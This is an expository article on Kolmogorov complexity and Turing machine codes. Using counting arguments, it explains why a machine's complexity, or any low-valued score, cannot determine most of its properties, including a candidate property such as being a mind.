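# Why Kolmogorov complexity cannot capture arbitrary properties of Turing machines: the counting argument and its consequences for measures of minds

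## Turing machines, their properties and Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because one line of code prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information and Chaitin a theory of randomness (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*).

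A program is a string, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity. A counting argument limits what we can infer from this number about the program, such as whether it is intelligent, pursues goals or has a mind. The complexity of a machine is a single number, at most about as large as the machine's code is long. The possible properties of machines are far more numerous. A property amounts to a yes or a no for each machine, so N machines have 2^N properties. Even 64 machines have 2^64, about 18 billion billion. Nearly all of these are arbitrary sets that nobody would have reason to name, and much of the dispute is about whether complexity can capture the properties people do care about any better.

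The argument combines standard results and is not a named theorem. It depends on exact definitions because "property", "the complexity of a machine" and "capture" can each mean more than one thing.

### Turing machines and their codes

Alan Turing proposed his machine in 1936 as a model of a person calculating with pencil and paper. It has finitely many internal states, an unlimited tape of cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that stands over one cell at a time. At each step, the machine follows the rule for its current state and the symbol under the head. The rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Turing machines can compute every function that a program in Python or C can compute, so "Turing machine" and "program" are interchangeable in what follows.

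Here is a machine with two states, A and B, and two symbols, 0 and 1:

| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | halt |

The machine starts in state A on a tape full of zeros. It writes a 1 and moves right, writes another 1 and moves back left, then moves left past the first 1. It writes a 1 in each of the next two cells to the left, turns back, reads a 1 in state B and halts. It has taken six steps and left four 1s on the tape. No two-state machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts runs for more than six steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) confirms this maximum with a computer-checked proof.

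The table fully specifies the machine and is easy to convert into bits. Lin and Rado (1965), in *Computer Studies of Turing Machine Problems*, packed each rule into four bits: one for the symbol to write, one for the direction (0 for left, 1 for right) and two for the next state, with 00 meaning stop. With A as state 01 and B as state 10, the four rules above become 1110, 1010, 1001 and 1100, which join to form the machine's code, the 16-bit string 1110101010011100. We can list all the valid codes in a fixed order and number them. A machine's number is its index, and a simple program can recover the code from it.

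Once machines have codes, one machine can take another's code as input. A universal machine can run any other machine when given its code. It stores the other machine's rules on one part of its tape and a copy of that machine's tape on another, and carries out the rules one at a time. A universal machine therefore serves as a programming language, and Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of descriptions written in that language.

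A Turing machine with n states, two symbols and a separate halting state needs 2n rules, one for each pair of state and symbol. Each rule specifies one of 2 symbols to write, one of 2 directions to move and one of n + 1 next states, so there are 4(n + 1) options for each rule. Lin and Rado therefore count (4(n + 1))^(2n) machines.

| States | Number of machines | Bits needed to number them all |
|---|---|---|
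| 1 | 64 | 6 |
| 2 | 20,736 | 15 |
| 3 | 16,777,216 | 24 |
| 4 | about 2.56 × 10^10 | 35 |
| 5 | about 6.34 × 10^13 | 46 |

The last column grows by roughly ten bits per state, while the middle column grows exponentially. The counting argument relies on this ordinary relation between the length of a code and the number of codes of that length.

Other conventions give different totals. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, have the head stay put when a machine halts, which gives 4n + 2 options per rule and 26,559,922,791,424 machines with five states. Blanchard and colleagues use no halting state. Their machines stop when they reach a state-symbol pair that has no rule, which gives 4n + 1 options and 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines. *On the Running Time of the Shortest Programs*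 (2009) allows 6n possible rules for each pair, or none, which gives (6n + 1)^(2n) − 1 machines, about 8.2 × 10^14 for five states. The number of machines grows in the same way under every convention, and the argument does not depend on which one is used.

All these totals count codes, and many codes describe machines that behave identically. Renaming a machine's states or changing a rule it never reaches alters its code but not what it does. By skipping such duplicates, Blanchard and colleagues had to examine only 181,385,789 of their 16.7 trillion five-state machines.

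### Properties of machines

A property here is any set of machines, and a machine has the property if it is in the set. This deliberately broad definition includes both "halts on every input" and a set chosen by tossing a coin for each machine. A property's values for the first N machines form a string of N yes/no bits, called its property table.

A property is nontrivial if at least one machine has it and at least one lacks it. The property of having at least one state is trivial because every machine has it.

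A more consequential distinction is between what a machine computes and how its code is written. Every machine computes a function. On each input, the machine either halts with an output or runs forever, in which case the function has no value there. A behavioural property depends only on this function, so two machines that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. "Halts on every input" and "adds one to any number it receives" are behavioural properties, and Bédard works through the second in detail. By contrast, "has exactly two states" and "has a code with an even number of 1s" are properties of the code. Adding a useless state with suitably chosen rules can change whether a machine has these properties without changing any of its outputs.

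Under the definition used here, running time is not a behavioural property, because a fast machine and a slow one can compute the same function. This rules out properties such as "halts within a hundred steps on a blank tape", even though they sound like facts about behaviour.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Fix a universal machine U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

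K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the length of the program p.

The blog post *The Complexity of Things* illustrates the idea with two strings of fifty digits. One simply alternates between 1 and 0, and the instruction "print 10 twenty-five times" reproduces it. If the pattern went on for a million digits, only the number in the instruction would change, and writing down a number n takes only about log n bits. (Logarithms here are to base 2.) The other string is

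00011101001000101101001000101111010100000100111101

and the best program anyone is likely to find consists of the word "print" followed by the string itself. A string is compressible when some program shorter than the string outputs it, and incompressible when K(x) is at least the length of x. Most strings are incompressible, or within a few bits of it.

The word "likely" is needed because K is not computable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains that one can approach the value from above by finding shorter and shorter programs for the string, but cannot in general tell how close the latest one is to the shortest.

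An upper bound on K is much easier to find. For any string x, the program that contains x and prints it has length |x| + c, where the constant c covers the print instruction. Similarly, a fixed program turns the index i into the code of the i-th machine, so that code has complexity at most log i + c. If the list is ordered by number of states, the index of any machine with up to five states fits into 46 bits, so the machine's code has complexity at most 46 plus a constant.

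These values depend on the choice of the universal machine U. However, the invariance theorem shows that switching to another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The proof uses only an interpreter, a program that runs programs written in another language.

Take two universal machines, U and V, and let p be the shortest program that makes V output x. Since U can run any machine, it can run V. So there is a fixed program q, an interpreter for V's language written in U's language, which makes U act as V would. Give U the interpreter followed by p, and U outputs x. The combined program has length |q| + |p|, and the shortest program for U can only be shorter or equal, which gives

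K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |q|.

The interpreter's length does not depend on x. Swapping U and V gives the opposite inequality with a second interpreter, so the two complexities of x differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter.

The input to U must also mark where the interpreter ends and p begins, which adds another fixed number of bits. The theorem also requires that U accept the inner program unchanged. Bédard describes a universal machine that requires the inner program to be rewritten as a long row of 1s. This machine can run every program, but the rewriting makes programs so much longer that no constant bounds the difference in length. From here on, "universal machine" means one that accepts the inner program unchanged.

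The constant may be large. It hardly matters for long strings, but Soler-Toscano and colleagues point out that it can outweigh everything else for short ones. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory is about how complexity grows as strings get longer, and that just saying "this string has complexity b" does not mean very much. Researchers disagree about how much freedom this leaves in the choice of U.

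K also has two versions. In the plain version, defined above, the universal machine can detect where its program ends. In the prefix-free version, the program must mark its own end, so no valid program is the beginning of another. This requirement is useful for turning program lengths into probabilities, because without it the sums involved become infinite. For a string of n bits, the two versions differ by at most a term of order log n, which is a few dozen bits when n is a million. From here on, K means the plain version, although Bédard and many others write C for the plain version and K for the prefix-free one.

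### Two meanings of a machine's complexity

K is defined for strings, and a machine is not quite a string. "The complexity of a machine" might therefore mean the length of the shortest program that prints the machine's code, or of the shortest program that gives the same output as the machine on every input where the machine halts and runs forever on every other input.

The complexity of a machine's behaviour exceeds the complexity of its code by at most a constant. If a program prints the code, adding a fixed instruction to run that code gives a program that behaves like the machine.

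The complexity of a machine's code can exceed that of its behaviour by any amount. For example, a machine that halts at once on any input can be given a thousand extra states that it never enters, with rules chosen by coin toss. Its code then contains thousands of random bits and is correspondingly complex, but its behaviour is unchanged and still has tiny complexity. Small machines show the same effect on a blank tape. Of the five-state machines that Blanchard and colleagues count, 21^9, or nearly 800 billion, share an opening rule that keeps the head moving right forever. Their other nine rules vary in every possible way but are never used.

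Two machines that compute the same function always have the same complexity of behaviour, which is desirable in a measure of what machines do. The complexity of the code depends on how the machine is written down, but it is more straightforward because the code is an actual string. For a machine M, K(M) will mean the complexity of its code unless otherwise stated.

### Three senses of "capture"

The claim that Kolmogorov complexity can or cannot capture a property is also ambiguous between the three readings below, which need different arguments.

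In the strictest sense, Kolmogorov complexity captures a property if K(M) alone determines whether each machine M under consideration has it. Equivalently, any two of these machines with the same complexity either both have the property or both lack it. The property "has a complexity below 1,000 bits" meets this condition by definition. Anyone who proposes to distinguish minds from non-minds by a complexity threshold is claiming that being a mind meets it too.

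A weaker claim is that the property is briefly describable, meaning that a program much shorter than the property table can produce the table. This concerns the complexity of the table, not of any single machine. For example, the table for the property of having an odd index alternates between yes and no, like the first of the two fifty-digit strings, and a short program prints it for any N. If coin tosses decide which machines have the property, the table is almost certainly about as hard to describe as a string of its length can be. Even when a property is briefly describable, K(M) alone may not be enough to determine whether M has it, because the short program that produces the table can use everything about the machines, including their codes.

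Finally, a property may be decidable, meaning that one algorithm correctly determines, for every machine, whether the machine has it. Over a finite set of machines, every property is decidable, because an algorithm can contain the list of correct answers, even if the list is long and has no pattern. Over all machines, the property table is infinite, and the property is decidable exactly when some finite program can print the table's entries in order forever without error.

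Many properties of a Turing machine's code, such as having exactly two states, are decidable by inspection. But by Rice's theorem, which Bédard proves, no nontrivial behavioural property is decidable. Some behavioural properties are still semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm eventually outputs yes for every machine that has the property and never outputs yes for one that lacks it. "Halts on at least one input" is an example. The algorithm runs the machine on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and outputs yes as soon as one of the runs halts. If the machine never halts on any input, the search goes on forever without establishing that the answer is no.

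## Why a machine's complexity cannot settle which properties it has

Complexity fixes a property, or captures it in the strictest sense, if some rule that uses only K(M) correctly determines whether each machine M under consideration has that property. A set of machines has far more properties than there are rules of this kind.

### Counting rules and properties

Let N be the number of machines whose codes are at most n bits long. For each of these machines, K(M) is at most n + c, where the constant c covers the print instruction. K(M) is a non-negative whole number, so it takes at most n + c + 1 values. A property that depends only on complexity assigns a yes or a no to each of these values, so there are at most 2^(n+c+1) such properties among these machines.

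The N machines have 2^N properties, and all but two of these are nontrivial. If every string of at most n bits is a code, N is 2^(n+1) − 1. Allowing codes to be one bit longer adds one possible value of K, which doubles the number of rules. It also doubles the number of machines, give or take one, which roughly squares the number of properties.

The count generously assumes that each rule is given the exact value of K(M), which no program can compute in general. Exact complexities contain information that no algorithm can extract from codes alone. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) cites a result by Kummer about the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no algorithm can solve. A string is random here if its complexity is at least its length. For every universal machine, there is a computable procedure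 that turns any program into a list of strings, at least one of which is random if and only if the program halts. Anyone who could look up complexities could therefore solve the halting problem. But Kummer's procedure requires the complexities of a whole list of strings, selected to suit the program in question, while a rule based on K(M) has only one number.

### An example with 2,047 machines

Let n be 10, and let every string of up to ten bits, including the empty string, be the code of a machine. We can arrange this by listing the machines and assigning strings to them in order of length. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) proves that applying a fixed computable function to a string raises its complexity by at most a constant. A fixed program can translate between the old and new codes in either direction, so switching codes changes a machine's complexity by at most a constant.

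There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 binary strings of at most 10 bits, and so 2,047 machines. If c is also 10, K(M) lies between 0 and 20. It then has 21 possible values, and there are 2^21, or 2,097,152, rules that assign yes or no to each value. There are 2^2047 possible properties of the machines, about 1.6 × 10^616. K(M) determines at most about one in 10^610 of these properties.

The gap widens as codes get longer:

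| Longest code | Machines | Values of K (c = 10) | Rules | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2,047 | 21 | 2.1 million | about 10^616 |
| 20 bits | 2,097,151 | 31 | 2.1 billion | about 10^631,305 |
| 30 bits | 2,147,483,647 | 41 | 2.2 trillion | about 10^646,456,993 |

The true value of c depends on the universal machine, and it is below 10 for at least one of them. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, builds a universal machine from the lambda calculus, a notation in which every program is a function that takes other functions as inputs. In Tromp's code, the four bits 0010 stand for the function that returns its input unchanged. Putting these bits in front of any string gives a program for that string, so c is 4. With this value, our example would have 15 values and 32,768 rules. For the prefix-free version of K, Tromp's upper bound works out at 432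 bits for a ten-bit code, which allows 433 values and about 2 × 10^130 rules.

Other universal machines may have a larger c. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal* (2025) quotes Kolmogorov's estimate that reasonable choices might make complexities differ by hundreds of bits, but not by tens of thousands. If c were 300, there would be 311 values and about 4 × 10^93 rules, which is still negligible beside 10^616. A c of several thousand would make the bound useless for codes as short as ten bits. But each extra bit of code length doubles the number of machines and adds only one value, so the machines soon outnumber the values whatever c is.

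Someone proposing complexity as a test for minds would probably choose a threshold rather than an arbitrary set of values such as 3, 8 and 17 bits. A machine would then be complex enough to be a mind if K(M) is at least t. With 21 values, there are only 22 threshold rules, one for each t from 0 to 21. Two of these are useless, since every machine passes when t is 0 and none passes when t is 21. If a mind must also not be too complex, the rule needs an upper limit as well, which raises the number of rules to 232.

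To refute a rule of any of these kinds, we need only two machines with the same complexity, one that has the property and one that lacks it. Exact ties are hard to exhibit because K is not computable, but near ties are easy to construct for a property such as halting on a blank tape. In Lin and Rado's code for two-state machines, the first four bits give the rule for state A when the head reads a 0. If these bits are 1100, the machine writes a 1, moves right and halts after one step. Changing the fourth bit to 1 keeps the machine in state A instead, so it moves right and writes 1s forever. The same change works for machines with more states, whose codes use more bits to name the next state.

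A fixed program can make or undo this change, so the complexities of the two codes differ by at most a constant that does not depend on their length. A complexity threshold classifies both machines the same way unless it falls in the small gap between their complexities, so it almost always misclassifies one of them.

### Counting only behavioural properties

Many of the 10^616 properties concern how a code is written, and we could reasonably disregard them, but behavioural properties are also far too numerous. For any string of twenty bits, some twenty-state machine writes it on a blank tape and halts, using one state for each bit. Twenty-state machines therefore compute at least 2^20, or 1,048,576, different functions and have at least 2^1,048,576 behavioural properties.

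By Lin and Rado's formula, 256 bits are enough to number all the twenty-state machines, so the complexity of such a machine's code is at most 256 bits plus a constant. The complexity of its behaviour has the same bound with a slightly larger constant. If the constant is a few dozen bits, a rule based on either complexity can use fewer than 300 values, but the machines behave in over a million different ways.

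### Rules that are only approximately right

For nearly all properties, complexity does not come close to giving the right answer for most machines. If it did, it might still be a useful measure despite the exceptions.

To see why, go back to the 2,047 machines and choose a property by tossing a fair coin for each one. All properties are equally likely to come up, so the probability that the chosen property meets some condition equals the share of all properties that meet it. Now take a single rule based on K. It agrees with each coin toss with probability 1/2, so on average it is right about half the machines. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it does much better. For N machines, the probability that the rule is right about at least a share 1/2 + ε of them is at most

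e^(−2Nε²).

With N = 2,047 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about −40.9, and the probability that this rule classifies at least 60% of the machines correctly is less than 2 in 10^18.

The probability that at least one of the 2^21 rules does this well is no greater than the sum of the probabilities that each one does (the union bound). That sum is at most 2^21 × e^(−40.9), or about 4 × 10^(−12). So for all but about four properties in a trillion, no rule based on complexity classifies even 60% of the machines correctly.

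The best rule answers yes for a given complexity if most machines with that complexity have the property. This does slightly better than guessing, because a group of coin tosses rarely splits exactly in half. The gain is largest when the machines are spread evenly over the 21 values, with about 97 machines at each. Even then, the best rule classifies only 54% of the machines correctly on average, and we could not find it without already knowing which machines have the property.

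For codes of up to twenty bits, there are about two million machines and 31 values of K, and the share of properties for which any rule reaches even 51% accuracy is below 10^(−172). The result is worse than for shorter codes because the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality grows with the number of machines, while the union bound grows only by a factor of two for each extra value of K.

Accuracy is a poor standard for rare properties, however. If one machine in a hundred is a mind, a rule that always outputs "no" is right 99% of the time. Coin tosses hardly ever produce such a rare property, since nearly all of the 10^616 properties belong to about half the machines. But rare properties also greatly outnumber the rules. The 2,047 machines have about 6 × 10^47 subsets of exactly twenty machines, compared with about two million rules. A rule chosen in advance that outputs "yes" for a tenth of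 all machines will do so for about two machines in a typical subset of twenty, the same as if we had picked a tenth of the machines at random.

These figures describe typical properties, and a particular property may still correlate with complexity, even strongly. One example is the property of having a code in which at least nine bits in ten are 1s. Grünwald and Vitányi show that when a biased coin generates a long string of n bits, the string's complexity is about n × H(p). Here p is the probability of a 1, and H(p) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable each toss is. The entropy is 1 for a fair coin and about 0.47 for a coin that comes up 1 nine times in ten. Codes dominated by 1s therefore have complexities below half their length, once they are long enough for the constants not to matter. Learning that a long code has such a low complexity makes it far more probable that 1s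 dominate it. This is still improbable, because many other kinds of code are equally compressible, such as a random first half followed by zeros.

Being a mind might correlate with complexity in this way, or more strongly. Counting properties cannot show whether it does, because that depends on facts about minds.

### Crowding at the top of the scale

Machines are spread unevenly over the values of K. There are 1 + 2 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1 programs shorter than m bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^m strings have a complexity below m. Since there are 2^n n-bit codes, setting m = n − d shows that fewer than one in 2^d of them has a complexity below n − d.

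With d = 10, this is fewer than one code in 1,024, or less than 0.1%, the figure that *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* (2010) gives. Shen combines the same count with the upper bound n + c to show that more than 99% of n-bit strings have complexities within a constant of n. For codes of a million bits, again with c = 10, more than 99.9% have complexities between 999,990 and 1,000,010. Nearly all machines with codes of this length therefore share just 21 of about a million possible values, hardly more than were available to distinguish between machines with ten-bit codes.

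Many strings have a complexity near the maximum for their length. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* proves that, at every length n, at least a fixed share of the n-bit strings have a complexity greater than n. This is because the number of programs of n bits or fewer is limited, and some of them produce strings of other lengths. For prefix-free complexity, the typical value is slightly different. *Complexity of complexity and strings with maximal plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity* (2012) explains that most n-bit strings have a prefix-free complexity close to n plus the complexity of the number n itself.

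Even in the small example, many machines must have the same complexity. At most 127 of the 2,047 machines can have complexities from 0 to 6, because only 127 programs are that short. The other 1,920 or more must share the 14 values from 7 to 20, so at least one value belongs to 138 machines or more. Any rule based only on complexity must treat these machines alike. If we choose a property by tossing a coin for each machine, the probability that 138 given machines all have it or all lack it is 2^(−137), or about 6 in 10^42.

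Meaningless codes can also score near the top of the scale. If we write a code by tossing a fair coin for each bit, there is a more than 99.9% chance that its complexity is at least its length minus ten bits. In a notebook entry called *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Cosma Shalizi doubts that Kolmogorov complexity is a useful measure of complexity at all, because it is "maximal for totally random things". He thinks it would be a good measure of randomness if we could calculate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a simulated biology whose organisms evolve under fixed rules. However intricate the winning organism looks, it is barely more complex than the program that runs the simulation. A few million random changes to the biology would raise its complexity enormously.

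Programs that people write are full of repeated patterns and compress well, so a program with a mind could be much less complex than most codes of its length. But meaningless codes exist at lower complexities too. Suppose we toss a coin k times, write down the results and add zeros until the code is n bits long. A program can print this code from the k random bits and the two lengths, and it almost certainly cannot be much shorter, so the code's complexity is close to k. For codes of a million bits, the difference is likely to be a few dozen bits plus a constant.

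A machine that halts at once can have a code as complex as we like if we give it enough unused states. If we measure the complexity of behaviour instead, a machine that prints k random bits and halts has a complexity of about k. So for any mind, some machine that does nothing of interest has nearly the same complexity. A mind might still require a minimum level of complexity, but no level could guarantee that a machine has one.

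### Other scores

The argument so far has used very little about Kolmogorov complexity except the number of values it can take. Suppose that some other score takes v different values on a set of N machines. A rule based on this score assigns a yes or a no to each value, so there are 2^v rules, and the score fixes exactly 2^v of the 2^N properties. It makes no difference whether the score measures length, speed, cost or performance on a test, or whether it measures the complexity of something other than the machine. Here are some possibilities for the 2,047 machines:

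| What the rule is based on | Most values it can take | Most properties it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no test | 2 | 4 |
| K(M), with c = 10 | 21 | about 2.1 million |
| K(M) and a second score with 21 values | 441 | about 6 × 10^132 |
| A percentage to one decimal place | 1,001 | about 2 × 10^301 |
| Ten yes/no tests | 1,024 | about 2 × 10^308 |
| The machine's index | 2,047 | all of them, about 1.6 × 10^616 |

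Combining scores helps more than refining one of them, because the numbers of possible values multiply. But even ten yes/no tests, with all 1,024 combinations of results in use, determine only about one property in 10^308. Eleven tests have 2,048 possible combinations, so a well-chosen set can give every machine a different one, and the tests together then determine every property.

A score determines every property only if no two machines share a value, which requires v = N. A score with unlimited decimal places can achieve this for any number of machines. For example, we could give the i-th machine on the list a score of 1/i. But this score only encodes the machine's position on the list. It identifies the machine, as a name would, without measuring anything else about it. Machines with neighbouring scores may have nothing in common except their positions on the list.

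Giving every machine a different score does not make thresholds much more powerful. The 2,047 machines then allow 2,048 threshold rules, one for each point at which we can cut the list ordered by score. For any single property, we can design a perfect score by giving 1 to every machine that has the property and 0 to the rest, but to assign those scores we must already know which machines have it.

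A rule based on names has the same problem. It can specify an arbitrary property only by listing whether each machine has it, which takes 2,047 yes/no entries in our example. This list is the property table itself, and the names only index its entries.

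## Why most properties have no short description

A table recording whether each of 2,047 machines has a given property takes 2,047 bits, one per machine. Naming one of the machines takes only about 11 bits, because 2^11 is 2,048. In general, for N machines, the table takes N bits and a name takes about log₂ N.

Some properties, such as having an odd index, have descriptions far shorter than a full table, but there are too few short programs to describe most properties. This limit applies to any method of description and is separate from the limit on rules based on K(M).

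### Counting short programs

A property table is a string of N bits, so the earlier count of short programs applies to it. There are 2^N possible tables, and each program prints at most one of them, so fewer than one in 2^d tables has a program more than d bits shorter than the table.

With N = 2,047 and d = 10, fewer than one property in 1,000 has a description of under 2,037 bits. Fewer than one in a million has a description of under 2,027 bits, and fewer than one in 10^315 has a description of under 1,000 bits. These figures overstate the fractions because, as Bédard points out, some short programs never halt, some print strings of the wrong length, and some print the same string as another program.

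The proof counts programs regardless of what they do, so giving them extra information doesn't change the bound. Suppose every program could read a file containing the codes of all 2,047 machines, their exact complexities and a note of which ones halt. There would be no more short programs than before, and each would still print at most one table. Bédard notes that the bound holds for any such auxiliary information. We must fix the file before choosing the property, since otherwise the file could contain the answer.

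The bound also holds for every universal machine, with no added constant, although the choice of machine affects which properties are the exceptions. It even holds for definitions in English, as long as each definition picks out at most one property. A property table for the machines with codes of up to 30 bits has 2,147,483,647 bits, or about 268 megabytes. A book of a million characters, at eight bits per character, has 8 million bits. Books of this length or shorter can therefore define fewer than one in 2^2,139,000,000 of the properties.

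Rare properties take fewer bits to describe because nearly all the entries in their tables are "no". We could pick out twenty of the 2,047 machines by listing their names at 11 bits each, which takes 220 bits. The order of the names does not matter, so a code that ignores it saves 61 bits, leaving about 159. The same count of short programs shows that most sets of twenty machines need nearly this many.

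If one machine in a hundred is a mind, we might describe the property of being a mind in far fewer bits than a table with one bit per machine. But the number of bits needed still grows in proportion to the number of machines. An arbitrary property shared by a fraction p of N machines takes about H(p) × N bits to describe, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For p = 0.01, H(p) is about 0.081, so a billion machines would require about 81 million bits.

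### Approximate tables

Suppose we accept a table with at most a fraction e of its entries wrong, where e is no more than one half. A program then describes every property whose table is close enough to the one it prints, so the program length needed to describe most properties depends on how many tables are that close.

To count them, toss a biased coin for each entry and flip the entry if the coin comes up heads, which it does with probability e. Any particular pattern with at most eN heads has a probability of at least 2^(−H(e)N), where

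H(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e).

The probabilities of all these patterns add up to at most 1, so there are at most 2^(H(e)N) of them. Each program therefore describes at most 2^(H(e)N) of the 2^N properties, and describing all the properties takes at least 2^((1−H(e))N) programs. To have that many programs, we must allow lengths of up to about (1 − H(e))N bits.

For 2,047 machines, the cost rises steeply with accuracy:

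| Share of entries that must be right | Bits needed | Share of the full table |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59 | 3% |
| 70% | 243 | 12% |
| 80% | 569 | 28% |
| 90% | 1,087 | 53% |
| 99% | 1,882 | 92% |
| 100% | 2,047 | 100% |

For any property, a very short description can get at least half the entries right, because either "always yes" or "always no" does so. Properties with short descriptions that are more accurate than that are as rare as properties with short descriptions of the exact table. Fewer than one property in 1,000 has a 60% accurate description of under 49 bits, or a 90% accurate one of under 1,077 bits.

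We can nearly achieve the description lengths in the table. A program can search for a small collection of properties such that every property is close to at least one of them. To describe a property approximately, we give the position of a close one in the collection. For 2,047 machines, this takes a few dozen bits more than the minimum, plus a constant for the search program.

A rough approximation can be much shorter than an exact description. Sixty percent accuracy takes only 3% of the bits in the full table, but that fraction stays the same however large the table is. For the two million machines with codes of up to twenty bits, it comes to about 61,000 bits. A rule based on K(M) has just one yes/no entry for each value of K, or 31 bits in this case, so such rules almost never reach 60% accuracy.

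### Machines that behave alike

Machines that compute the same function must have the same entry for a behavioural property, so we cannot fill in each machine's entry independently. If nearly all machines behaved in one of a few ways, every behavioural property might have a short description.

Programs that only print a string are enough to show that programs of the same length can behave in many different ways. Suppose each machine's code is a program for a fixed universal machine, and the print instruction takes c bits. For any string x of n − c bits, the program "print x" is n bits long. There are 2^(n−c) such strings, and each program prints a different one, so n-bit programs behave in at least 2^(n−c) different ways.

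There are about 2^(n+1) machines with codes of up to n bits, so duplication reduces the number of independent entries by a factor of at most 2^(c+1), however long the codes are. If c is 10, the factor is at most 2,048, and machines with codes of up to 30 bits have at least 1,048,576 different behaviours. The bound is weak for very short codes. For codes of up to 10 bits, it guarantees at least 64 behaviours if c is 4, as it is for Tromp's machine, but only one if c is 10.

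We can now choose a behavioural property by tossing a coin once for each behaviour. Its full table almost certainly has no short description, even though many entries repeat. If a short program printed the table, a fixed amount of extra code could make it print only the entries for the print programs, whose codes are easy to recognise. The extended program would be a short description of 2^(n−c) independent coin tosses, which almost never have one. For codes of up to 30 bits and c = 10, the table of a typical behavioural property therefore needs about a million bits or more.

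The result for approximate tables does not carry over as easily. If print programs make up only one machine in 2,048, a table can be wrong about all of them and still be more than 99.9% accurate. To use the earlier result, we would have to measure accuracy over distinct behaviours, counting each once, instead of over machines.

### All machines at once

If a property is defined over all Turing machines, the table listing which machines have it is infinite, so every program is shorter than the table. The question is then whether any program can print the table, and one can only if the property is decidable.

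We can list all the programs, just as we listed the machines' codes, but we cannot list all the properties. The proof uses the diagonal method, which, as Bédard explains, Georg Cantor invented to show that no list contains all the real numbers. Suppose that someone claims to have a complete list of properties, which begins as follows:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
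| Property 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Property 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| Property 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Property 4 | no | yes | no | no |
| New property | no | yes | no | yes |

We construct the new property by reversing each entry on the diagonal. It differs from Property 1 on Machine 1, from Property 2 on Machine 2, and so on. It is therefore not on the list, which we assumed was complete.

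The programs that print infinite tables can be listed, so at least one property has no program. In fact, almost every property has none. If we choose a property by tossing a coin for each machine, the probability that a given program's table matches every toss is zero. Because we can list the programs, we can add up these probabilities, and the total is zero. With probability 1, the share of entries that any given program gets right also tends to one half, so in the long run no program approximates the property better than guessing.

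The same reasoning applies to definitions of properties that no program can decide. A definition in a fixed language is a finite string of symbols, so we can list all the definitions, and most properties have no definition on the list.

The first N entries of a table can have a short description even when no program prints the whole infinite table. For example, no program prints the infinite table for halting on a blank tape, but about log N bits plus a constant are enough to describe its first N entries.

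### Proofs that name no examples

Claude Shannon used a similar count to study electrical circuits in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). The modern version concerns circuits of logic gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. Such a circuit computes a Boolean function, which gives a yes or a no for every combination of n input bits.

If we add one machine to our 2,047, we can give each of the 2,048 machines its own 11-bit name. A property of these machines is then a Boolean function with 11 inputs. A circuit that computes this function takes a machine's name and outputs whether the machine has the property. The circuit is another kind of description of the property, and its size is the number of gates.

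To specify a gate, we choose one of the 16 functions of two bits and decide where its two inputs come from. In a circuit with n input bits and S gates, each of these can come from any input bit or any gate, so there are 16(n + S)^2 options for each gate. With 11 input bits and 113 gates, this gives 246,016 options per gate and about 2^2,024 circuits. This count already includes smaller circuits, because we can pad them with unused gates. There are 2^2,048 properties, so fewer than one in 20 million has a circuit of 113 gates or fewer.

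In lecture notes on circuit complexity, Beame and Sabharwal (2004) state that, for large n, nearly all Boolean functions of n inputs need at least about 2^n/n gates. They also cite a 1965 theorem by Lupanov that about 2^n/n gates are enough for every function. Nearly all functions therefore need almost as many gates as the hardest one. With 100 inputs, a typical function requires about 10^28 gates.

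Neither Shannon's argument nor the count of property tables identifies a specific hard case. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) makes this point about circuits. The results for explicit functions, which we can specify and compute efficiently, are much weaker. The main method for obtaining them is gate elimination, which fixes some inputs and counts the gates that become unnecessary.

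Yianni and Allahyar (2026) trace the progress of this work in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*. Blum proved a bound of about 3n gates for one function, and no one improved on it for more than thirty years. Li and Yang then reached 3.1n. The highest bound that Yianni and Allahyar cite is Mishra and Santhanam's, which is 4n minus a term of order log n. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), published a month earlier, credits Mishra and Santhanam with 3.5n. For 100 inputs, a bound of 4n is about 400 gates, compared with 10^28 for a typical function.

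Yianni and Allahyar's own result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. Although 3-SAT is among the most studied problems in computer science, they raise the lower bound for their encoding of formulas only from n − 1 gates to about 2.43n. The simplest form of their method, gate elimination, may not give much stronger bounds. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026), in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*, cite a proof that one formal version of the method cannot give a bound above 5n, but some gate elimination arguments fall outside that version.

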